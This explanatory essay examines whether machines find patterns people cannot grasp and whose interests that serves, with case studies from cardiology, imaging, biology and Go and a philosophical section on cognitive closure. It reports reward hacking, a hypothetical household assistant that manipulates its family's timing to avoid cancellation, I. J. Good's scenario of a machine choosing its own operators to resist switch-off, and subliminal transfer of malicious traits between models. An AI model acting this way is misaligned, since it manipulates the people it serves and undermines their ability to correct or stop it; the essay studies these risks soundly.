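# Machine pattern recognition beyond human reach, and whose interests it would serve

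## What does it mean for a machine to find patterns beyond human reach?

Pattern recognition is the branch of computing that finds regularities in data. A pattern here means a relation that holds often enough to support a prediction or an action. For example, dark clouds come before rain, and a certain run of card payments comes before a report of fraud. People find patterns by watching, remembering and testing hunches, while machines do it by adjusting numbers until their outputs fit a large stock of examples. Machines have already found relations this way that people had overlooked, including some that nobody can yet explain. This raises a worry, early forms of which date to the 1950s, that a machine or its owner could act on patterns no one else can follow, for ends that don't benefit other people.

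That worry combines several claims, which people tend to accept or reject together. The claims are easier to tell apart if you know roughly how a machine finds a pattern.

### How training finds a pattern

Take a delivery company that wants to know in advance which parcels will arrive late. It has records of past parcels, and each record holds a thousand facts (the depot, the weekday, the weight, whether it rained at noon) along with the outcome. Treat each fact as a cue *x*, with the value +1 if it points towards a late arrival and −1 if it points the other way. The program keeps one adjustable number, a weight *w*, for every cue. To make a forecast it multiplies each cue by its weight, adds up the results, and squeezes the sum *s* into a probability *p* between 0 and 1:

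*s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₁₀₀₀*x*₁₀₀₀,  *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*))

All the weights start at zero, so every parcel gets a probability of 0.5, which is useless. Training consists of correcting the weights. The program takes a record, computes *p*, and compares it with the outcome *y* (1 for late, 0 for on time). An error score puts a number on the miss; a common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the program gave to what really happened. Calculus then shows which way to move each weight so that the score shrinks, and for this simple model the rule fits on one line:

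new *w* = old *w* + η(*y* − *p*)*x*

Here η is a small step size. If the first parcel came late and η is 0.01, then *y* − *p* is 0.5 and every weight moves by 0.005, upwards if its cue had pointed to late and downwards if it had not. Most of that movement is noise. But over a hundred parcels, a cue that is right 52% of the time gets about 52 nudges up and 48 down, which leaves its weight about four nudges higher, while the weight of a worthless cue fluctuates around zero. The useful cue gains weight even if nobody suspected beforehand that it mattered. The nudges change in size as the forecasts improve, but the logic stays the same.

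A neural network puts layers of further sums between the cues and the forecast. A simple non-linear step follows each layer, because without it the stack would reduce to a single sum. The correction runs backwards through all the layers, and in a large modern model it adjusts billions of weights. The numbers in the middle then start to track features of the input. In the parcel network, one of them might come to be high whenever rain, a hilly route and a heavy load coincide, because having such a number lowers the error. Researchers call an internal state a representation if it tracks a feature of the input and affects the output. The designers chose the data, the layout and the error score, but they did not write the representations and have to look for them afterwards.

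The patterns machines find can be surprisingly orderly. In a survey of such work, *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) cites the well-known case of word vectors, where subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gives a result close to the numbers for "queen". It also cites language models that represent the days of the week in a circle and use the circle for arithmetic that wraps around, such as counting five days on from Thursday.

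The parcel network is a predictor, which outputs a forecast and leaves a person to decide what to do about it. Developers can also train an agent, a system that chooses actions to bring about some result. They replace the error score with a reward for good outcomes, let the system act many times (often in a simulation), and strengthen whatever tended to come before reward. The weights and corrections work in much the same way. But an agent already uses the patterns it finds to choose actions, and the reward strongly influences how it uses them.

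### A thousand weak cues

Suppose that each of the company's thousand cues is right 52% of the time, barely better than a coin flip, and that the cues err independently. If they all vote on each parcel, an average of 520 votes will be correct, with a standard deviation of √(1000 × 0.52 × 0.48), or about 15.8 votes. The majority is wrong only when the number of correct votes falls more than 20 below average. This happens for roughly one parcel in ten, so the vote is right about 90% of the time.

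A dispatcher on the loading dock could hardly learn this from experience. Telling a 52% cue from a coin flip takes about 4,900 cases by the usual statistical standard (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real effect). A dispatcher who saw twenty parcels a day and kept perfect count would need a working year to test just one of the 1,000 cues.

The program can make useful forecasts without establishing any cue's direction with certainty. With only 500 records, it gets the direction of a cue right about 81% of the time, which is poor, but a vote using those directions is still right on about 79% of new parcels. At that stage, the typical cue would fail any ordinary test of significance.

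The 90% accuracy in this example depends largely on the cues being independent, and real cues rarely are (rain slows every van at once). If the errors of each pair of cues correlate at just 0.01, accuracy drops from 90% to about 65%. Summing a thousand weak cues can reach 90% under favorable conditions, but we shouldn't expect that accuracy from every collection of weak evidence.

People can also confirm very quickly that the whole vote beats chance, even if they learn what it is made of very slowly or never. If the vote really is right nine times in ten, about a dozen parcels are enough.

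### Missed, unexplained, untranslatable

"Beyond human reach" can mean three things of very different strength.

A *missed* pattern is one that people had not noticed but understand once they are shown it. For example, a baker's till records might show that rye bread sells out the day before a public holiday. The baker had never noticed this, but immediately understands that customers are stocking up.

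An *unexplained* pattern is one that people can confirm and use but cannot yet say why it holds. Doctors gave aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. Whether a pattern counts as unexplained depends on what people know at the time.

An *untranslatable* pattern would be one for which no adequate human concept exists or could be formed. No everyday example is possible, but by analogy, a dog can learn that its owner stays home on some mornings without being able to grasp the idea of a public holiday. It is disputed whether any machine's patterns are beyond people in the same way. Pierucci and colleagues argue that language models may contain such patterns, which they call "xeno-representations".

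Lacking a word is a much smaller limitation. Pierucci and colleagues point out that Russian speakers have to use different words for lighter and darker blue, while English has one word for both. English speakers can still see the difference.

The thousand weak cues do not fit neatly into any one of these grades. Each cue alone is a missed pattern, perhaps a dull one, that the dispatcher could understand if shown it. But nobody can add up all thousand in their head, and a full explanation of why the program flagged a parcel could not be much shorter than the list of cues. A pattern can therefore be too large for people to follow even when every part of it is ordinary.

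### Whose ends the pattern serves

Finding a pattern does no harm until the pattern is used. *Divergence* here means using a pattern for a purpose that does not benefit the people affected. Such a purpose can come from three places.

A model's owner may want it to find patterns that benefit the owner, even if using them harms other people. For example, a shop may use a pricing model to identify customers who never compare prices, so that the shop can charge them more.

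The objective may be faulty. Suppose a school buys a reading app whose makers trained its model to raise quiz scores, which are a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for what people want. The model finds the kinds of question that each child can guess and serves more of those, so scores rise but the children's reading does not improve. Neither the school nor the makers wanted this result, which researchers call reward hacking.

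The machine may instead have aims of its own. For example, training might leave a household assistant with a tendency to keep itself running. It could learn what mood the family is in when they cancel subscriptions, and bring up the bills at other times. This is the most speculative of the three examples, because people disagree about whether training produces anything that should be called an aim.

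Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a chapter of a textbook on AI safety, divide the risks differently, into misuse (people deliberately using AI to do harm), misalignment (systems pursuing goals that differ from what people intended) and systemic risk (harm that emerges from AI's place in society and that no single actor intended). Their misalignment category covers both the reading app and the scheming assistant. Their misuse category is narrower than the owner's case above, since the shop only wants revenue and need not wish anyone ill. A systemic harm may be the sum of many small divergences, each caused by an ordinary owner or an ordinary bad proxy. Grey and Segerie warn that most real cases mix their categories.

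### The concern as an argument

With these terms in hand, the worry becomes an argument with four premises.

1. Machines find patterns that people have missed, cannot explain, or cannot put into concepts at all.
2. When a machine or its owner acts on such patterns, the people affected cannot follow what is happening.
3. Something other than human benefit steers that use.
4. The advantage gained is large, and it escapes the checks (competitors, regulators, courts, tests before release) that would normally limit it.

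If all four hold, people stand to lose a great deal without seeing how or being able to stop it. But any one of them could fail while the others hold, and the conclusion would then be unsupported.

A lender's model might reveal something no banker had noticed and still use six inputs that any customer could read on a page, so people can follow it. A weather service might forecast from patterns that no meteorologist understands, but it publishes the forecast to everyone, and anyone can check it against the next day's weather. The hidden pattern serves the public in that case, so the claim about steering fails. A trading firm's opaque model might serve only the firm and do little for the public, but it earns a small fraction of a per cent, and only until rivals compete that away.

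The premises can fail separately, but they are not independent. When people cannot follow a use, a bad aim behind it is harder to notice and most checks work less well, so strong evidence for the second premise should also raise confidence in the fourth. The argument needs only a weak version of the first premise. The patterns need not be untranslatable, and a thousand dull cues that nobody can add up would suffice if the gain was big enough.

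### Who has stated the concern

The premises arrived at different times and from different people, and hardly anyone has asserted all four together.

In 1959, the British mathematician I. J. Good predicted that machines would come to design better machines, and said the important thing would be to give them "the aim of serving human beings" (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) describes a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Good expected it to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" whose behaviour his own theory of the brain would partly explain. He thought machines would design its successors, but declined to guess on what principles. He also wrongly thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth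 century.

By 1970 Good was writing about how to keep such a machine in check. In a passage that Muehlhauser reproduces, he argued that switching off the power might not work, because the machine could recommend its own operators, choose older men who did not fear for their jobs, and later replace them with robots. He concluded that people should watch the machine's "motivation", as they do with politicians. Good's machine wins because it is cleverer in general, and his arguments hardly involve hidden patterns.

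*The Age of AI* (2021) was written by former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and MIT computing dean Daniel Huttenlocher. Its main example is halicin, an antibiotic that researchers found with a trained model. Kissinger and his co-authors wrote that AI had "detected aspects of reality humans have not detected, or perhaps cannot detect". Two years earlier, in *The Metamorphosis*, an essay for The Atlantic, they had noted that driverless cars sometimes creep forward at a red light along with impatient human drivers, though none of the driving rules given to the cars suggest it. They asked what else AI might be learning without people's knowledge.

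Retellings tend to drop the "perhaps." The authors ask whether there is a form of logic that humans cannot achieve, but Kumar, in a friendly review, says they assert that AI can explore aspects of reality that people may never directly know.

The three authors disagreed with Good about AI's aims. They held that AI has no intention or motivation of its own, but allowed that it is likely to reach its assigned objectives by unintended means. Their view leaves two of the three sources of divergence, the owner and the faulty objective.

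The law scholar Marc Rotenberg (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Galileo's Telescope*, objected to a different claim, the book's prediction that people "will remain unaware" of what machine learning is learning. He read it as technological determinism, since governments were already working on rules for AI that people could trust and hold to account. If he is right, the second premise depends partly on policy, because people will be unable to follow the uses they allow to stay opaque. But Rotenberg also worried that AI could help companies evade rules. He recalled that Volkswagen had arranged for its cars to meet emissions rules during tests and ignore them otherwise, and he invited readers to imagine what a sophisticated system with data on past enforcement could do. Volkswagen's scheme was the work of the system's owner, and it required only a way to tell a test from ordinary driving,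 not an exotic pattern.

The forecast that comes closest to describing untranslatable patterns is *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (Steinhardt, 2023), which extrapolates from the language models of the day to a hypothetical "GPT2030". Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, expected developers to train such a model on data that people have no feel for, such as molecular structures, network traffic, low-level machine code and brain scans. One reason was that pairing language with, say, proteins is commercially useful, because users can then ask for explanations and make edits. The other was that developers were running out of text, while astronomy would soon produce exabytes of data a day (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes) and genomics about a tenth of an exabyte. Steinhardt thought a model trained on such data might gain an intuitive grasp of fields in which humans have little experience,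 "including forming concepts that we do not have".

Steinhardt said the properties he listed were his median predictions and might be wrong. He also expected uneven abilities, so a model might understand stars and genes much better than people do and still struggle with basic physical tasks. In the post, he wrote little about a machine's own aims. He worried that people would use such a system for hacking, or for manipulation after it had the equivalent of thousands of years of practice on human behaviour.

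By 2026, "alien" was the fashionable word for AI. Grey and Segerie quote Connor Leahy, the head of the AI company Conjecture, applying it to AI systems in 2023, but it gained standing in September 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published an essay titled *An Alien Mind*, which describes AI as "grown more than designed" (Pachocki, 2026). Pierucci and colleagues fairly complain that people use the word for quite different things. It can refer to an unfamiliar origin and mix of abilities, or to goals that depart from human ones but that a person could still describe. It can also refer to missed patterns, which are ideas that people were unlikely to think of but would grasp at once on hearing them, or to distinctions that people have no concept for. A model could have any one of these properties without the rest, so an argument that AI is alien in its abilities does not by itself support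 the claim that its concepts are untranslatable or that its goals are hostile.

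## What have machines found that people had missed?

The claim that machines find patterns that people can't is the easiest part of the argument to check, because researchers have published cases and outsiders have had the chance to challenge them.

### A warning sign in the heartbeat

Sudden cardiac death kills about 300,000 people a year in the United States. An implanted defibrillator can stop many of the heart rhythms that cause it, but doctors have difficulty identifying who needs one. Cardiologists mostly decide by ultrasound, which measures how much blood the left ventricle pumps with each beat. Many people who die never had the ultrasound or had a normal result, and most defibrillators implanted because of an ultrasound result never fire.

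Obermeyer and colleagues (2026), in *An ECG biomarker for sudden cardiac death discovered via deep learning*, looked for a better sign of risk in the electrocardiogram (ECG), a cheap ten-second recording of the heart's electrical activity. They trained a standard 64-layer neural network on Swedish ECGs, with outcomes taken from death certificates. The whole collection held more than 440,000 recordings from roughly 180,000 patients, according to Scientific American's *AI found a hidden heart-risk signal in 100-year-old ECG technology*. The network put about 2.2% of patients in a high-risk group. Their rate of sudden cardiac death was 7% a year, compared with 4.6% for patients the ultrasound flagged. The ultrasound had not flagged more than 86% of the network's high-risk patients.

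The network still misses most of the people who die suddenly. In the draft sent to referees, the network's high-risk group contained about 20% of the sudden deaths, and the ultrasound's contained about 18%. The network's gain comes mainly from finding different people than the ultrasound does.

The team also tried the network on American and Taiwanese records without retraining it. They measured its performance by AUC, the chance that a score ranks a random person who has the outcome above a random person who does not, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The draft gave 0.84 for sudden death in Sweden, 0.77 for sudden death in Taiwan and 0.79 for the American records. One of the referees whose reports Nature published pointed out that the American records contained dangerous heart rhythms, not sudden deaths, and that the Taiwanese patients had all come to an emergency room. The referee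 called some of these comparisons "forced" and suggested dropping them. Obermeyer's team agreed that the differences make the figures harder to interpret but kept the tests because no single definition of sudden cardiac death is perfect. Keeping them seems right, because they make it hard to dismiss the signal as a quirk of Swedish equipment, although they don't show how many sudden deaths the network would catch in an American clinic. The draft also reported an AUC of only 0.59 for deaths that did not involve a faulty rhythm, so the network was not simply detecting frail people.

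To find out what the network was responding to, Obermeyer's team trained a second network to gradually redraw a low-risk patient's ECG until the first network scored it as high-risk. Cardiologists already knew many of the features that changed, but the medical literature had not described one of them, a slight slurring at the end of the R wave (the tall spike in each beat) in lead aVL, one of the views of the heart that an ECG records. MRI scans of some high-risk patients showed diffuse scarring that could cause the slurring, but Obermeyer told Scientific American that this link is preliminary because nobody has confirmed it with biopsies. Patient Care Online (2026) noted that the method also needs prospective validation and randomised trials before it guides treatment.

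The slur counts as a pattern people had missed, because a cardiologist can learn to see it, but the network also uses other information. A referee found it surprising that a single lead should matter so much. When the team checked, they found that predictive power was spread broadly across the leads, and only the part visible to people was concentrated in aVL. The rest is unexplained for now and resembles the parcel company's thousand weak cues.

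### Sex from the eye, race from the X-ray

In *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning* (2018), Poplin, Varadarajan, Blumer and colleagues trained a network at Google to predict heart disease, using photographs of the back of the eye from 284,335 patients. The network could also tell a patient's sex from the photographs, with an AUC of 0.97, which eye doctors could not do and had no reason to attempt.

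Five years later Delavari, Ozturan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, tried to turn that ability into something people could use. They trained their own network, studied images showing which regions influenced it, and wrote down 14 guesses about how male and female retinas might differ. Nine held up on a separate set of photographs, and five of those held up again on a third set. Male eyes had longer vessels with more branches and more branching points, vessels that covered more of the upper outer part of the retina, and a darker area around the optic nerve. Ophthalmologists who had previously done no better than chance did much better after the team taught them these signs.

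So a good part of the pattern can now be explained by differences that people had missed. Some of it probably remains unexplained, because five average differences, each with plenty of overlap between men and women, seem unlikely to add up to an AUC of 0.97.

How networks recognise race has proved harder to explain. Gichoya, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, found that networks could predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, with AUCs between 0.91 and 0.99. Radiologists can't do this. Body mass index, the mix of diseases and breast density each predicted race only weakly, so these obvious explanations failed. The networks still did well when the team filtered the images until a person saw little more than a grey rectangle.

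*Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (William Lotter, 2024) partly explains how networks can identify a patient's race from a chest x-ray. Some of the signal comes from how hospitals take and process the images. The angle of view, for example, differs on average between groups of patients. To that extent, the networks had learned differences in hospital practice. Nobody has fully explained the rest of the signal.

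### Repeats in the DNA of a virus

In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that agents running its model Claude had made a discovery in biology "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The discovery concerned reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Biologists value them as laboratory tools, and public databases hold a huge number of uncharacterised ones.

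Sequence databases are too large for anyone to read, so biologists write programs that collect relatives of a known enzyme and sort them by features chosen in advance. These programs miss oddities outside those features. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Anthropic's technical account, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues wanted to know whether language models could examine the sequences as well as sort them. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours. According to figures collected by Goel (2026) in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*, they examined more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, picked out some 3,500 candidates and wrote detailed reports on the best 20. One agent, reading raw DNA beside an enzyme from a jumbo phage (an unusually large virus that infects bacteria), flagged a stretch that repeated at regular intervals.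 It counted the repeats, measured the gaps and searched the literature for earlier descriptions.

The company named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptase. It consists of the enzyme, a partner gene and an array of units about 200 DNA letters long. During infection, the array produces separate short RNAs. Its layout resembles that of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing. Nobody knows what ART does, and there is no evidence so far that it edits anything.

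Parts of the finding had already been published. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* cites a 2021 article in the Journal of Virology that described such an enzyme in a phage, along with the non-coding region next to it. The claimed novelty is in noticing the repeats and connecting them with the partner gene.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputes even that. He told the New York Times, in a report republished by The Irish Times as *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), that he first came across these enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the repeats more than a year before the announcement. The group, which called the systems "jumbotrons", had not published its findings but had used Claude throughout, and Mestre had given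 Claude drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript on the subject. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said many people in the field knew of the systems. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biologists had no access to them.

Mestre concedes that he cannot prove a leak. He told CNN, in a story carried by Scripps News as *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, that he now finds it more plausible that people with prior knowledge steered the search more than the word "autonomous" suggests. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist in Texas, noted that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists. But Yoon and colleagues cite session transcripts in which Claude finds the repeats by reading the DNA directly. Anthropic has not described the exact prompts,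 though, so outsiders can't judge how broad the instruction was.

The dispute over credit doesn't much affect the grade. Anyone who looks at the right stretch of DNA can see that it repeats, so this is at most a pattern people had missed, and if Mestre is right, a few people had already noticed it. The function of the repeats is unknown, but that is common in biology. Scientists noticed the CRISPR repeats in 1987 and needed about twenty years to establish their function.

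### A Go move and an optics bench

AlphaGo, a Go program from the AI company DeepMind, played Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players alive, in Seoul in March 2016. In the second game, its 37th move was a "shoulder hit" on the fifth line from the edge. A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally against an opposing one, and players learn as children to make it only on the third or fourth line. Some spectators thought the operator had put the stone in the wrong place. Marc Lanctot, who watched with DeepMind colleagues in London, recalls in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) that their commentator fell silent for a moment and that the room spent the next hour or two trying to work out AlphaGo's plan.

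AlphaGo won the game, and the move is now part of what Go players know. A successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games. Over 40 days of training it arrived at the standard corner sequences that people had refined over many centuries, then dropped some of them for its own, which top players now study. Lanctot also points to a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues, who found that professionals' play had improved since such programs appeared. Move 37 was unexplained for an afternoon and is now a missed pattern. (Researchers have since tried to teach grandmasters chess ideas taken directly from inside a program.)

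People can understand a pattern a machine has found and still choose not to use it. Markus Zijlstra, an expert at the board game Diplomacy, played against Meta's program Diplodocus. When playing Germany, the program tended to open with a fleet and leave its western border thinly defended. Zijlstra told Dharna and colleagues why the opening works and said it would probably improve his average result. He still won't play all of it, because he hates the thought of throwing away a game he could have done well in. People had missed the opening partly because experience teaches them to avoid such risks.

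Around 2014 the physicist Mario Krenn, then a student in Anton Zeilinger's group in Vienna, was trying to design an experiment that would entangle three photons in a particular way, with each photon having more than two possible states. After failing by hand, he wrote Melvin, a search program that used no neural network. *Automated Search for New Quantum Experiments* (Krenn, Malik, Fickler and colleagues, 2016) describes how it works. Melvin picks parts at random from a list of mirrors, beam splitters, holograms and crystals, arranges them in a simulated experiment and calculates the resulting quantum state. If the state meets the target, the program removes unnecessary parts and reports the design. It also saves useful combinations as new parts for later searches.

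Melvin produced a design for the state Krenn wanted, and the Vienna group built the experiment and reported success in 2018. Another of Melvin's designs overlapped the light paths from several crystals so that nobody could tell which crystal had made the photons. Dharna and colleagues list such designs among the proposals that people first dismissed as impossible and later validated. Krenn's group worked out why the design worked and turned it into a general method they named entanglement by path identity. People had missed this pattern too, and the physicists could check every step because the program works with equations they already trusted.

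### Image features that look like noise

In all of these cases except the leftover parts of the medical signals, people could eventually see something in the evidence. Some patterns may contain nothing a person could see.

Researchers have known since about 2013 that a tiny change to a photograph, invisible to people, can make a neural network classify a dog as a cat. Most took this for a defect. Ilyas, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that the changes work because they alter real evidence that people can't perceive.

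Their definition is short. Let the label *y* be +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, and let a feature *f* assign a number to each picture *x*. The feature is useful if *y* · *f*(*x*) is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive after an opponent has altered every picture in the worst way that a small limit allows:

average of [ min over permitted δ of *y* · *f*(*x* + δ) ] > 0

A non-robust feature is useful but fails this second test. A sum of many faint cues, for example, can be good evidence and still be very easy to manipulate. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers. Suppose a feature adds some of them and subtracts the others. An opponent who shifts each number by 0.01 in the chosen direction changes the total by 30.72, although no single pixel has changed enough to notice.

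To test whether networks rely on such features, the team slightly altered each training picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes, until a trained network assigned it to a different class chosen at random. They then labelled the picture with that class. To a person, the altered pictures look mislabelled, such as a clear photograph of a dog with the label "cat". The team trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It got 63% right, compared with 10% for guessing and about 95% for normal training.

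In a stricter version, the wrong labels followed a fixed rule: every cat was labelled "deer" and every dog "frog". A network that learned from visible shapes would call real cats deer and score close to zero, but the trained network scored 44%. The faint alterations must have carried information about real cats, because nothing else in the training set could have taught the network the correct labels.

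Later work narrowed the claim without overturning the experiment. Preetum Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed alterations that fool a network but that a new network learns nothing useful from, so some adversarial examples are defects. Li, Wang, Guo and Wang (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, found that non-robust features lose most of their usefulness when a network learns by other methods, such as filling in hidden parts of an image, which suggests that the features are tied to classifying images. People may also perceive these features to some degree. Veerabadran, Goldman, Shankar and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, asked volunteers, for example, which of two altered pictures looked more like a cat when neither showed one. The volunteers picked the one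 altered towards "cat" slightly more often than chance.

These features are unexplained patterns, and they are closer to untranslatable than anything in medicine or games. People understand why such features can exist and can measure how well they predict, but nobody can point to one in a photograph and say what it is.

### A liking for owls, passed on in numbers

The other kind of invisible pattern appears in text written by models. Developers often train one model (the student) on the output of another (the teacher). In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le, Chua and colleagues (2025) instructed a teacher to love owls, then had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that wasn't made up entirely of numbers in the expected format. A student trained on these lists named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

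Worse traits also passed from teacher to student. The team trained a teacher to write insecure code, which made it give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. Even after they removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its lists, the student gave harmful answers to about one open question in ten, while students of normal teachers almost never did. Neither people nor language models could find the trait by reading the lists.

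The effect largely vanished when teacher and student came from different base models, and a piece of algebra shows why a shared origin matters. Suppose that both start from the same weights θ₀ and that the teacher has since moved by a small amount Δ. Let *J* be the table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the starting model's by roughly *J*Δ. The student trains to close that gap, and the usual correction moves its weights by η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ, where η is again the step size. To see whether this takes it towards the teacher, multiply the step by the teacher's own movement:

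Δ · (η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ) = η‖*J*Δ‖² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's. This holds whatever the inputs are about, even if they are just lists of numbers. If the student starts from different weights, it has a different *J*, and this is no longer guaranteed. The algebra makes the effect unsurprising but doesn't predict its size, because it covers only one small step and real training takes thousands.

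In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf, Barez and Brox (2025) reproduced the effect in other models and traced it to the small share of the text where teacher models with different leanings would have written different things. Skipping those parts in training mostly stopped the transfer. Minor changes such as rewording the prompts did too, so the effect looks fragile.

People therefore understand the general cause of the pattern in the numbers quite well, but they haven't explained the pattern itself. It contains no information about owls or the world, and only a model with nearly the same weights as the one that wrote the numbers can pick it up. That makes it poor evidence that machines understand nature more deeply than people do, and rather better evidence that people can't vet training data by reading it.

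### Hospitals mistaken for disease

Some apparent discoveries are only shortcuts, which Geirhos, Jacobsen, Michaelis and colleagues (2020) define in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* as rules that work on the usual tests but fail when conditions change. Hospital data contain many such shortcuts.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), Zech, Badgeley, Liu and colleagues pooled X-rays from several American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34% of the images from Mount Sinai in New York, but in only about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health. A network could identify the hospital almost perfectly, partly from the metal markers that technicians place in the corner of the image. In the pooled data from these two sources, a rule based only on the hospital would reach an AUC of 0.86. The pneumonia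 networks did worse on images from a new hospital in three of the team's five comparisons.

A shortcut is a real pattern in the data that people had overlooked, but it isn't a pattern in the disease. High accuracy on records from the same source as the training data therefore proves little, and the Taiwanese and American tests of the heart network, though awkward, count for more than its Swedish score. Lotter's result indicates that part of the race signal is also a shortcut.

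### Superhuman programs that lose to a trick

The best-known machine discovery came from Go, which also provides the best warning against reading too much into one. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave, Tseng and colleagues (2023) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a free program far stronger than any person. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, with less than a seventh of the computing power used to train KataGo.

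Amateurs can beat the program that defeated KataGo, which won with a trick rather than by playing well. The trick is to let KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then slowly surround the ring from outside. KataGo plays as if the ring were safe until it is too late to save it. A decent human player would see the danger. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the research team, learned the method and beat a leading program in 14 games out of 15 without a computer's help.

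In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng, McLean, Pelrine and colleagues (2024) then tried to repair the weakness. They trained the AI on positions that contained the trick, ran repeated rounds of attack and defence, and replaced the network with one of a different design. The defences helped against known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all of them.

KataGo uses patterns that no person had found, but it can't reliably tell whether a group of stones can be captured, as every club player can. Its skill seems limited to the kinds of position that came up when it played against itself. This weakness doesn't diminish move 37, but a pattern that has worked for a machine may still fail when an opponent has reason to break it.

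### How many go beyond "missed"

Three of the eight findings (move 37, the optics designs and the phage repeats) are only patterns that people had missed. The other five are at least partly unexplained: the heart signal, sex in the retina, race in X-rays, the noise-like image features and the owl numbers. People have already worked out some of the pattern in the heart and the retina.

None of the eight cases establishes an untranslatable pattern. It's hard to see what would, since failing to find a concept is weak evidence that there isn't one. In 2018 the retinal patterns seemed as hard to explain as the X-ray patterns do now, and it took five years and 14 guesses to explain them in part. The five signs found may be only the part that fits human concepts, and the rest may be untranslatable. But for the heart signal and the image features, where there is some evidence about what makes the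 patterns hard to explain, the obstacle appears to be the large number of faint cues, as it was with the late parcels.

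## Can people come to understand what the machine has found?

Further study may explain a pattern that nobody can explain today, as it did with the signs of sex in the retina. Some philosophers think the world also contains facts that no human mind could form a concept of, so further study would not always be enough. A machine built differently from a human mind might find such facts and act on them, and then no explanation would help the people affected.

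### The case for permanent limits

The philosopher Colin McGinn gave the idea its usual name in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). A kind of mind is "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property. Monkeys can grasp things that rats can't, and people can grasp things that monkeys can't. McGinn saw no reason why the series should end with us. A property that is closed to one kind of mind could still be an ordinary part of nature.

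McGinn's own example was whatever property of the brain produces consciousness. People know consciousness through introspection, which doesn't show them the brain, and when they look at a brain they see only tissue. McGinn argued that they can't infer the connection either, because what people infer to explain their observations of matter is always more matter. This is the weakest step in his argument, since physicists have inferred fields and curved space-time, which resemble nothing anyone has ever perceived.

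Thomas Nagel had reached a similar view in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974). A person could learn everything about how a bat's sonar works and still have no concept of what it is like to perceive by sonar. Nagel concluded that there are facts beyond the reach of human concepts. He compared them to the transfinite numbers, which would have existed even if the Black Death had killed everyone before Georg Cantor discovered them. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), he imagined people who stay at the mental age of nine all their lives. They can talk, hold beliefs and get around, but they can't understand general relativity. Nagel argued that if such people are possible, so are beings who can understand things that we can't.

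Nagel's bat example doesn't help much with machines, because it concerns experience, and anyone can measure a pattern in data from outside. His example of people who permanently have the minds of nine-year-olds is more worrying, because they can't understand a theory, and a machine might well arrive at theories.

### More distinctions than descriptions

Pierucci and colleagues support their case for xeno-representations with a mathematical argument that possible distinctions outrun human descriptions.

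At any moment, the state of one layer of a language model is a list of *m* numbers, *z* = (*z*₁, …, *z*ₘ). *Z* is the set of all states the layer could be in. A distinction sorts these states into two groups, so each distinction amounts to a subset of *Z*. For example, one subset might contain the states that occur when the text is about Paris.

People describe distinctions with finite strings of symbols, in English, algebra or computer code. You could number every such string, putting shorter strings first and using alphabetical order within each length, so the descriptions are countable. Each description picks out at most one subset, so we can label these subsets *D*₁, *D*₂, *D*₃ and so on.

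If we treat the activations as exact real numbers, *Z* is infinite, and we can choose an endless series of different states *z*⁽¹⁾, *z*⁽²⁾, *z*⁽³⁾, … We can then build a new subset *P* that, for every *n*, contains *z*⁽ⁿ⁾ exactly when *D*ₙ does not. *P* differs from *D*₁ on the first state, from *D*₂ on the second, and so on down the list. It therefore appears nowhere in the list, so no description specifies it. This is Cantor's diagonal argument, and it implies that the undescribed subsets vastly outnumber the described ones.

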